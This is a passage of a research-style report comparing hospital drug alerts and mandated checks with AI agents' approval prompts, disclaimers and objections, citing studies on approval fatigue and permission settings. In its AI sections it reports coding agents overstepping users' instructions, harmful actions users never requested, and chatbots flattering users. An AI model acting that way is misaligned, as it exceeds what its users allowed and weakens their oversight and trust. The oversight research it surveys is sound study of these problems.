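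One possible improvement is to make the pharmacist responsible for the next step. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, the plan for an 18-month randomized trial, describes an alert with a button that sends the prescription to a pharmacist, who reviews the case and recommends any changes. A distracted doctor would then only have to remember one click instead of a phone call.

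### Full blocks and how people get around them

The Yale researchers reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, and most of the studies that measured whether care changed as intended found that it did. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, according to TechTarget. Three favored the hard stop, and one of those showed savings from preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference. None of the 32 articles compared how often each type of alert harmed patients, so the Philadelphia trial's central question remained open.

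The review also found that people evade blocks they dislike. At one hospital, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They stopped using the note template, and the hospital's records did not improve. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered the block. In a third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment and left inaccurate and contradictory records.

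All three were responses to a block that a person could get past by filling in a field, or avoid by changing what she entered. The software can check that the field is filled in, but usually not that the entry is true. A false entry may be worse than an override, because the next doctor may rely on it. Hospitals with better results had involved staff in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the good reception of its block to how rarely it appeared.

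A hospital can also remove an option from the ordering screen, leaving nothing to override. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* reviewed studies that did this, mostly for laboratory tests, and all of them reported fewer tests and lower spending. Doctors lose almost no time because no warning appears. But spending would fall whether the tests no longer ordered were wasteful or necessary, and a doctor who needs a removed test may not realize why she can't find it.

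### Interruption, effort or being seen

Interruption alone seems to have the least effect. It ensures that a doctor sees the warning, which matters when she doesn't already know what it says, as the Sanford painkiller alert suggests. In the Philadelphia painkiller trial, interruptive alerts did no better than a passive notice, even when they required a reason.

Warnings change behavior when overriding them takes enough effort. Doctors at Leuven overrode 88.2% of the most serious alerts despite having to type a reason and a password, while the phone call in Philadelphia stopped more than half of the orders, at least for 10 minutes. In principle, effort could separate good overrides from bad ones, because a doctor whose patient urgently needs the drug should be the most willing to make the call. The four delays show how this can fail. A busy doctor may put off a necessary call as readily as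 an unnecessary one, and the patient suffers for it.

Making reasons visible to colleagues may better separate doctors who have a good reason from those who don't. A doctor with a good reason loses little by writing it where colleagues can read it, but a doctor without one has to write a weak reason or leave a statement that she gave none. That could explain why the written justification in Meeker's trial worked when the required reason in the painkiller trial did not. The emails also worked, even though they interrupted no prescription and took almost no effort to read, which supports the idea that doctors care how their prescribing compares with their peers'.

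The evidence for this is only suggestive. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature* points out that the written justification in Meeker's trial increased both effort and social pressure, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The two Philadelphia trials also concerned drug combinations that doctors sometimes have good reason to prescribe, while Meeker's clinicians mostly knew that the antibiotic would not help and prescribed it anyway. Social pressure may be useful mainly when clinicians already know that a prescription will not help. A fair test would give all doctors the same text box and tell only half of them that colleagues could read what they wrote.

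## When the law requires a check: opioid records and medical scans

Hospitals and software firms chose most of the warnings and blocks described so far, and the federal rules on drug-interaction checks gave them wide freedom. In two other US cases, lawmakers placed requirements directly on clinicians. State laws required doctors to look up a patient's opioid history before prescribing an opioid, and a federal law required them to consult guideline software before ordering a scan for a Medicare patient. The opioid laws reduced prescribing, but the scan law never took full effect.

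### Opioid databases that doctors could ignore

A prescription drug monitoring program is a state database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor can use it to see whether a patient takes very high doses or gets opioids from several doctors ("doctor shopping"). Nearly every state has one, and most at first let doctors decide whether to check it.

Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, found that prescription databases had no effect on signs of opioid misuse in Medicare's drug program when doctors weren't required to check them. "Must access" laws, which require doctors to check, reduced those signs significantly. The effect was stronger when the law required checks in broad circumstances, not only when the doctor was suspicious. One likely reason is that a doctor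 can avoid the narrower requirement by deciding that she isn't suspicious.

*Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022), which appeared in an economics journal in 2024, tries to explain why such laws work. In the other studies it reviews, the amount of opioids prescribed per resident fell by 8% to 18%, and signs of misuse fell by 8% to 26%.

The obvious explanation is that many doctors had never checked the database. In Kentucky, only about a third of eligible prescribers had registered with it by June 2012. The state began requiring searches the next month, and within a few months about 95% had registered. Monthly searches rose from under 100,000 to over 350,000.

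An older policy suggests another explanation, that effort may matter more than information. Until the early 2000s, some states made doctors fill in a three-part paper form for the most tightly controlled drugs, with copies for the doctor, the pharmacy and the state. These programs greatly reduced opioid use, though the form didn't show doctors the patient's other prescriptions. The early electronic databases, which collected data from pharmacies and took doctors almost no effort, had little effect. However, the paper forms may also have reduced opioid use because the state's copy made doctors feel watched.

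### How Kentucky's law separates effort from information

Alpert and colleagues used insurance claims for about 16 million emergency department visits by adults under 65. Emergency patients generally can't choose a doctor known to prescribe opioids freely. The doctors usually know little about their patients' histories, so the database could be informative, but they are short of time, so searching it is a burden.

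The researchers compared Kentucky with 34 states that had no such law, and adjusted for the decline in prescribing already under way in Kentucky. The law reduced the share of visits that led to an opioid prescription by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 26%. Without that adjustment and other controls, the estimate would have been 5.2 points.

To separate the two explanations, Alpert and colleagues assume that a doctor prescribes an opioid when she thinks the benefit justifies the effort of writing the prescription. The law adds a login and a search to that effort. For some patients, the benefit was just enough to justify the original effort but not the added steps, so the doctor sends them home without an opioid and without opening the database. She looks up everyone else's records and may decide that the risk is too high if she finds recent opioids, but has no new reason to refuse if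 she finds none.

A patient with no opioid history can therefore lose a prescription only because of the hassle of checking records, while a patient with a history can also lose one because of the information in them. The table shows how far prescribing fell for each group, in percentage points.

| Reason for the visit | No opioid prescription in the past six months | At least one in the past six months |
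|---|---|---|
| All visits | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fractures and kidney stones | No detectable fall | 3.3 |
| Low back pain, headaches, sprains and strains | 4.5 | 8.3 |

*Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Opioids* (2024), a summary by the American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, describes the first group as patients "without problematic histories". The paper defines that group more strictly, because a single opioid prescription after a tooth extraction would put a patient in the second group.

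Prescribing fell by 1.5 points for patients with no opioid history on record, which Alpert and colleagues attribute to the hassle of checking. They estimate that it fell by 1.9 points more for patients with a history, and they attribute that difference to the information in the records. Patients with a history made 38% of the visits, so information reduced prescribing by about 0.7 points overall (0.38 × 1.9). That is 31% of the total fall of 2.3 points, and hassle accounts for the other 69%.

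Doctors did use the information. Among patients who had recently obtained opioids from three or more prescribers or pharmacies, prescribing fell by almost 9 percentage points, or about 20%.

### How firm the 69% is

The split between hassle and information depends on the assumption that, among patients with similar diagnoses, hassle deters doctors equally whether or not the patient has an opioid history. A doctor who already suspects that a patient is seeking drugs might refuse him at once to avoid checking the records. Hassle would then have a larger effect on patients with a history, and the calculation would overstate the effect of information. If patients with a history tend to be in worse pain, doctors might be more willing to check their records, and the calculation would understate it. Alpert and colleagues argue that these differences are probably small, because patients near the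 threshold for a prescription must look similar to the doctor.

A second calculation in the same paper averages the results for separate groups of diagnoses, and by this method information accounts for about 50% of the fall in prescribing. More than half of that figure comes from fractures and kidney stones, which make up only 6% of visits. Total prescribing for these conditions hardly fell, so dividing the information effect by the total fall gives a ratio of 12. Averaging the falls in percentage points instead gives information a share of about 27%, close to the original estimate.

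A larger concern is that "hassle" here includes everything the information can't explain. For example, the law may have reminded doctors that the state could see what they prescribed. Alpert and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because the database had existed since 1999. But patients without an opioid history who still got a prescription received about 5% fewer days of medicine. Their doctors had already done the search, so hassle can't directly explain the shorter prescriptions. The mix of patients may have changed, or doctors may have become more cautious.

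The estimate also comes from one state, Kentucky. The researchers tested how often a state without the law would show a change as large as Kentucky's by chance. Under the strictest version of the test, they could not rule out zero effect on overall prescribing, though under the other versions they could.

Ukert and Polsky (2023), in *How Do “Must-Access” Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Address Opioid Misuse?*, examined several states from 2010 to 2014 and found that only the broadest laws reduced prescribing after an emergency visit. They attributed most of the initial fall to the hassle of checking records, but most of the reduction in long-term outcomes to the information in them. This is plausible, because the effort of one search affects one prescription, while every doctor who later looks up the patient can see the record. Ukert and Polsky compared the same two groups of patients,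 so their division of the effect between hassle and information is open to similar doubts.

### Which patients lost their prescriptions

The hassle of searching the records reduced opioid prescribing more for some conditions than for others. For fractures and kidney stones, which usually call for an opioid, prescribing held steady at about 64% of visits, and Alpert and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 1.44 points. For low back pain, headaches, sprains and strains, which usually don't, it fell 6 points from 38%. Doctors seem to have done the search when they thought the patient needed the drug. If so, the hassle improved prescribing by making doctors decide which patients were worth a search.

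That result covers only 20% of visits, though. The other 80% involved conditions that the researchers could not classify as suitable or unsuitable for opioids. Prescribing at those visits fell by about 2 percentage points from 21%, and the study can't show whether the patients who went without opioids were better off.

The study also has no measure of pain. Prescriptions for other painkillers rose by 0.7 points, less than a third of the fall in opioid prescriptions, but insurance claims don't include medicines that people buy without a prescription. Patients with no opioid history made about 15% fewer emergency visits over the following year. They may have been healthier, but a patient whose back still hurt might have stayed away because the last visit hadn't helped. Among patients with an opioid history, long-term opioid use fell by about 3%.

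### The scan law that Medicare could not enforce

Congress tried to reduce unnecessary CT, MRI, PET and nuclear medicine scans through the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* explains that clinicians or their staff would have to consult approved software when ordering one of these scans for a Medicare outpatient. The software would report whether the order matched guidelines called appropriate use criteria, or that none applied. Clinicians could still order the scan, but CMS planned to require clinicians whose orders departed most from the guidelines to seek approval in advance.

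Congress wanted consultations to begin in January 2017. CMS instead ran a voluntary period from July 2018 to December 2019, followed by a testing period in which it did not deny claims that lacked proof of a consultation. It extended the testing in July 2020 because of the pandemic and later postponed enforcement until at least January 2023. Before then, it announced that testing would continue until further notice. In November 2023, CMS paused the program and withdrew its regulations, effective January 1, 2024.

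CMS paused the program mainly for administrative reasons. The law made payment for a scan depend on proof, in the claim, that the ordering doctor had consulted the software. The facility performing the scan often has no part in that consultation, but it would lose the payment if the proof were missing. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations*, CMS concluded that its claims system could not check this in real time. It expected to deny an extraordinary number of valid claims, which would delay or prevent care. A summary by the American College of Radiology quotes CMS as having "exhausted all reasonable options" for running the program as the law required.

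CMS encouraged clinicians to keep using the software voluntarily and did not conclude that it was useless. It can't abandon the program permanently because the 2014 law still requires it. As of March 2026, CMS had set no date for a restart.

Congress may change the law instead. Two senators introduced the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act in May 2025, and a House version followed in October. On July 14, 2026, three House members who are doctors included the ROOT Act in the Patients First Act, a wider bill on Medicare payments (AuntMinnie, *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*).

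Under the new version described in *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* (Baugh, 2026), clinicians would still have to consult the software, but the software would report to CMS directly, and the result would not affect payment for the scan. Doctors who often departed from the guidelines would not automatically need advance approval. Instead, CMS would study how to improve compliance and report to Congress in 2031.

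Baugh, a lobbyist who advises an association of imaging managers, thought the bill could pass after the November 2026 midterm elections. A former member of Congress, writing in Mondaq's *A Physician's Perspective On Medicare Physician Payment Reform*, did not expect the Patients First Act to become law in 2026.

### What the scan software did in a randomized trial

In *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (2019), Doyle, Abraham and colleagues tested software that met the law's requirements. They randomly assigned 3,511 clinicians at Aurora Health Care, the largest health system in Wisconsin, to use it or to order scans as before. The trial ran for a year from December 2016.

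Clinicians at Aurora already had to choose the type of scan and the reason for it from lists when they ordered one. The software combined these choices with the patient's age and sex and scored the order from 1 to 9, usually within two seconds. If the score was below 7 and a better option existed, a box showed the score and the alternatives. The original order stood unless the clinician chose something else. The box was a soft stop that took very little effort to use, because the clinician did not have to log in anywhere or look anything up.

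Clinicians without the software ordered an average of 17 scans that would have triggered the box. The software reduced that number by 1.1, or about 6% (confidence interval 0.13 to 2.11 scans). The total number of expensive scans fell by about 2%, which could easily be chance. One reason the total fell so little is that the box often suggested another expensive scan. For the average clinician, 69% of the boxes suggested at least one.

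Earlier studies had found that scans of doubtful value fell by 50% to 80% after such software was introduced, though these before-and-after comparisons could not isolate its effect. A large Medicare demonstration found little or no effect, but its software failed to score about two-thirds of the scans it was meant to cover. Aurora's software left fewer than a quarter unscored, so poor coverage probably doesn't explain the small effect in the trial.

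The effect did not fade during the year, and Doyle and colleagues saw no sign of alert fatigue. But each clinician with the software ordered only about 15 scans that met the main criteria for a warning, or one every three or four weeks. That is too few to show how doctors would respond to several warnings a day.

Clinicians could also have avoided the box by changing the stated reason for the scan. For example, changing "headache" to "thunderclap headache", a sudden and severe type, raises a head CT's score from 3 to 9. Doyle and colleagues found no evidence that clinicians did this, but called their test limited.

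The trial gives some reason to doubt the savings that supporters of the ROOT Act expect. The act is projected to save Medicare about $2 billion over 10 years (Imaging Technology News, 2026), or about $200 million a year. That is at most about 5% of the more than $4 billion Medicare spent on expensive scans in 2014. The trial's results for all expensive scans are compatible with anything from a 5% fall to a 2% rise, so savings of the projected size are possible but near the optimistic end of the range. The American College of Radiology, which supports the bill, also wrote most of the guidelines in the software that Aurora tested.

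### Why the source of the effect matters

Kentucky's search and Aurora's box both showed doctors information before they acted, but only the search took much effort. Comparing their results directly would be unfair because opioids and scans differ in too many ways. Kentucky is the better test in one respect, because some patients had nothing in the database that could count against them. Researchers could look for similar cases elsewhere, for instance by checking whether a required warning also reduces orders for patients whose warnings contain no bad news.

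A required check that works by informing doctors changes their decisions only when the record contains something relevant. It can't prevent a mistake that the record doesn't reveal. For example, when a Kentucky patient with back pain had a clean history, his doctor found no reason in the database to withhold the opioid. The check also depends on accurate information, and doctors may learn to enter whatever produces a good score.

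A required step that works by adding effort affects every patient, and its benefit depends on how well doctors judge which patients are worth that effort. Kentucky's doctors seem to have judged well for patients with fractures. As with dismissed alerts, though, patients are harmed when a doctor judges badly. The effort can also lead some doctors to stop prescribing. Alpert and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some Kentucky doctors who had seldom prescribed opioids stopped doing so after the law took effect, apparently because of the trouble of registering and searching. Their patients with broken bones may have had to go elsewhere.

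The hassle takes time even when it changes nothing. Alpert and colleagues cite an estimate of 13.5 hours a year for a family doctor, worth $1,664. The effect of the hassle also lasts only as long as the step remains difficult, much as the written reasons in the antibiotic trial lost most of their effect after the prompts ended.

This creates a dilemma for states that want to make the opioid databases easier to use, for instance by linking them to doctors' record systems. Easier searches give doctors more information but remove the effort that discouraged poorly justified prescriptions. Alpert and colleagues estimate that removing this effort entirely would raise opioid prescribing for conditions such as back pain by at least 2.8 percentage points, or 7%. They assumed that doctors would never prescribe an opioid after seeing a recent one in the database, so the true increase could be larger.

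The estimate leaves out the time that doctors would save, and it may understate what they would learn from more searches. Alpert and colleagues cite a study that found fewer opioid deaths in states that linked the two systems. They suggest that states could safely reduce the hassle if they also added features that steer doctors toward the guidelines, such as alerts about high-risk patients. Doctors would have to divide their attention between those alerts and the ones they already override.

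## AI systems that warn or ask permission: the record so far

The doctors in Kentucky and Wisconsin made their own decisions while a law or a box on the screen slowed them down. People who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, have already handed over many decisions and see only those the agent refers back to them. Agents usually do this with an *approval prompt*, a request for permission before taking an action. AI systems also attach disclaimers to their answers, give legally required reminders, and sometimes object to what a user wants to do. Most figures on approval prompts come from programmers, who were the first to use agents at scale.

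### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which was public by late March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%. Approving a prompt corresponds to overriding a drug alert, because in both cases the person goes ahead. Both rates are near the top of the range of override rates that reviewers have found for drug alerts.

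Approval rates also have the same weakness as override rates. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a user who read each one carefully would still approve nearly all of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and most of the 3% that users turn down would be harmless. The rise from 93% to 97% is not good evidence of growing fatigue either, since the two figures may cover different users and kinds of prompt.

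Users are much less likely to approve when Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. Anthropic interprets this as people scrutinizing plans more closely than single commands. This is plausible because a plan appears once, is in ordinary language, and concerns the user's own goal. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% partly reflects how often plans differ from what users wanted.

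### A planted danger

A software company can test people's attention more directly than a hospital can, by planting a known danger and counting who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run.

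The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, which automatically reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). By comparison, doctors at Hospital B, an invented example, accepted 20% of warranted alerts.

Anthropic also found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

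The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work. The testers used an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, and early laboratory studies of browser warnings exaggerated carelessness for a similar reason. Some testers may not have recognized the command as dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it was announcing auto mode as the new default. But the figure could also be too high, because the planted command was clearly dangerous and many real ones would be harder to spot.

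The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Students who saw app permission warnings for three weeks showed a similar decline, but the testers' decline happened within one session. The testers may have become habituated, or approving 50 harmless prompts may have led them to expect that prompts in this study were harmless. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been working faster than the others.

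Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

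A prompt can shift blame to people even when they approve it without reading it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Doctors are in a similar position when the medical record system logs each alert they ignore.

### When users turn the prompts off

Doctors usually can't switch off the drug interaction alerts their hospital requires, but most users of a coding agent can turn off its approval prompts, and many do. Users who find the prompts annoying may therefore turn them off altogether instead of just ignoring them.

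In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.

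Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favorably, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still go uninterrupted.

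Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping something dangerous was not among the five most common reasons. The interruptions therefore show that users were paying attention to the work, but not necessarily that they were guarding against harm. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and users who dislike the tool presumably stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are probably those who like it.

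By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a permission prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

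*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). One prompt, for example, asked permission to run a Python setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained. People mostly report things that go wrong, so the 80 cases can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, but they do show that some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session without it.

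### Asking only about what matters

Developers have begun to sort requests much as hospitals sort alerts. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing AI agents finds that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain. The report cites Anthropic and the search company Perplexity, which both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness, because users who get used to the prompts stop examining them. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that agents should ask a person only about higher-impact or uncertain actions.

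The companion report describes OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. These levels roughly match a soft stop, supervision and a full block. The report favors a mixture of tools, such as reviewing plans before work starts and flagging irreversible actions. It summarizes expert opinion and company practice, and includes no trial comparing one arrangement with another.

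Asking permission only for irreversible actions could eliminate nearly all prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would see about one prompt for every 125 actions. But the estimate relies on a model's classification of each action in isolation, and reversible actions can also do damage. For instance, an agent might copy a confidential file to a place where others can read it before anyone removes it.

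Judging actions in isolation is a weakness because steps that are each acceptable can together produce a forbidden result. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder, which is fine, and later share that folder with an outside contractor, which is also fine for most folders. A prompt about the second step would not reveal the problem unless it mentioned the first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that restated the user's intent and spelled out the combined consequence, and compared it with a log containing the same evidence. Reviewers who saw the display understood more and decided faster. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be confident about that difference.

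Another way to reduce prompts is to let users write the rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of work by an agent that sometimes exceeded the user's request. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own policies, which could allow an action, forbid it or tell the agent to ask. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. A policy that tells the agent to ask only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be no more attentive.

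Auto mode goes further and removes the person from most decisions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Auto mode would catch about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so five in six of its blocks would be false alarms. A doctor would tire of alerts with that many false alarms, but auto mode sends its blocks to the agent, which usually looks for a safer method and involves the user only if it can't make progress, for example after three blocks in a row. Sending alerts to pharmacists worked in a similar way.

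The 17% also shows what users give up. Anthropic said in that earlier post that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems. Even so, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

In 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, Salerno and colleagues asked programmers how they decide whether to approve an AI agent's actions. Respondents said they considered an action's risk, its scope and whether it fitted the task, and that they looked less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. These are self-reports, and people who approve out of habit may not notice that they do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect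 fatigue.

### Medical disclaimers that disappeared

A disclaimer such as "I am an AI, not a doctor" is a passive warning. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often chatbots include one. They collected 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines. Between February and April 2025, they asked every model, including older ones that were still available, each question three times.

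| Year of the model's release | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the long-run trend is less certain than the table suggests. The evidence for the fall from 2023 to 2025 is stronger. Disclaimer rates also differed greatly between developers within a single year. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

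Sharma and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like an error. Two of the four models from that year gave no disclaimers and a third gave hardly any, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included one for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Weighting the four models equally gives an average of about 10%, so disclaimers on images became about half as common.

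Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count. Some of the decline could therefore be a change from "I am not a doctor" to "you should see one". The second message is arguably more useful because it tells the reader what to do.

Disclaimers were least common in answers about drug safety and interactions, the subject on which hospitals warn most. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 0.3% of those answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health. With images, the models gave more disclaimers for high-risk cases than for low-risk ones, a little like a tiered system, though nobody outside the companies knows whether a developer intended this.

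Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case. Their study measured how often disclaimers appear, not whether readers act on them, so it can't show that the decline in disclaimers harmed anyone. A notice on every answer can't help a reader tell wrong answers from right ones, and hospitals' experience suggests that people would soon stop noticing it. Adapting the notice to the severity of the case is easier to defend. The researchers also found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. That could be reasonable, since warnings from a more accurate model are more often false alarms, but a reader who trusts a mostly accurate model may also be less likely to check its wrong answers.

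Placement can weaken a disclaimer. Google has said that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice. But Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong. Chrome's old "Not secure" label had a similar problem.

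### Reminders on a timer

Two US states require companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to interrupt long conversations. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, telling users they are not communicating with a human. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, users the operator knows are minors must be reminded at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

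These laws require the reminder after a fixed amount of time. The drug-interaction rule at least requires some sign of danger in the record, whereas a three-hour reminder appears at the same point for a user writing a comic story and for one who has stopped seeing friends. A teenager who chats for two hours every night might never see it. But a fixed interval is easy to check, and the company doesn't have to judge who is vulnerable. Users also see the reminder far less often than doctors see drug alerts, so fatigue is less of a worry than whether the message tells users anything they don't know.

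### Objecting to the user's plan

Unlike a disclaimer, an objection concerns a particular decision. In their published behavior documents, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to voice concern when a request seems mistaken, but to leave the final decision to the user. In drug-alert terms, such an objection is a soft stop if the model waits for an answer and a passive notice if it doesn't.

The nearest thing to a count of how often AI systems warn or ask permission is the data on Claude Code's pauses. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of the pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. It was mostly asking what the user wanted, not telling the user they were wrong. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

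Developers have a commercial reason to keep objections rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which chatbots validated users more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted these chatbots more than less flattering ones. Users may therefore rate a model that objects when it should lower than one that agrees.

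In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's suggestion when it was wrong, compared with showing the suggestion along with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped less with people who enjoy effortful thinking less, who may have needed the help most.

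Doctors in Kentucky could avoid the required search by not prescribing, but people using the forcing designs could avoid the effort only by guessing or accepting the suggestion unread. The designs also differ from an approval prompt, which shows the agent's proposal first and asks for a yes or no, so the person never has to form her own view. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own.

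Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points in an agent's work. They also want employers to rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognize fatigue and have them keep practicing their skills. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens the skills needed to oversee it, because a person who only approves work gets less practice at doing it. The argument draws on decades of automation research, but the proposals have not been tested together. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a multidisciplinary seminar in 2025, wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI "are yet to be understood".

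## What the record predicts for AI warnings to busy principals

Suppose a law or a company's board required every AI system to warn its principal, such as an executive, a government official or a military commander, before carrying out an instruction that it judged harmful or mistaken. An executive tells the system to send layoff notices this afternoon, and the system finds an agreement in the company's files that requires the company to consult the union first. The system has to tell her about the agreement before it sends anything, and she can then stop or go ahead.

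The studies of alerts and warnings covered doctors, web users and programmers, and none tested a rule like this one. Any forecast about executives or commanders is therefore an inference, and its value depends on how closely their situation resembles that of a doctor facing a drug alert.

### Where the comparison with doctors holds

A principal who worked through an AI system all day could easily see as many warnings as a doctor does. She would presumably tire of them too, as Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done within a single session.

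Competing demands on clinicians' attention when a warning appeared seemed to matter more than their yearly workload. This suggests that a commander reading five messages at once would miss more warnings than one reading a single message, while an executive's full calendar might make little difference.

Drug database vendors over-warned because they feared lawsuits over a missing interaction. AI developers could come to fear the same thing, especially if the rule punished missing warnings but not needless ones. So far they seem to worry more about annoying people, judging by the steep fall in medical disclaimers since 2022. They also sell to the people who receive the warnings, and users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. If a legal duty also made developers fear blame, they would likely (again an inference) give many vague cautions, which protect them with little effort, and few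 blunt objections, which irritate customers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospital doctors usually can't switch off the drug alerts their employer requires. A principal may be able to switch off an AI's warnings, and almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Even if her board forbids changing the setting, she might use a different system or give the instruction to a member of staff. This suggests that needless warnings would do more damage here than in a hospital, because an annoyed principal can remove the useful warnings along with the rest.

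Many important decisions are rare. An executive may approve one merger a year, which is too seldom to get used to a warning about mergers. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, which most users rarely saw, kept its effect for at least four months. But if the merger warning appeared in the same box as the system's remarks about travel expenses, she might close it as quickly as she closes those. Rare decisions also make a warning hard to evaluate. If one merger in five is a mistake, the company would wait five years on average for one case that showed whether the warning worked.

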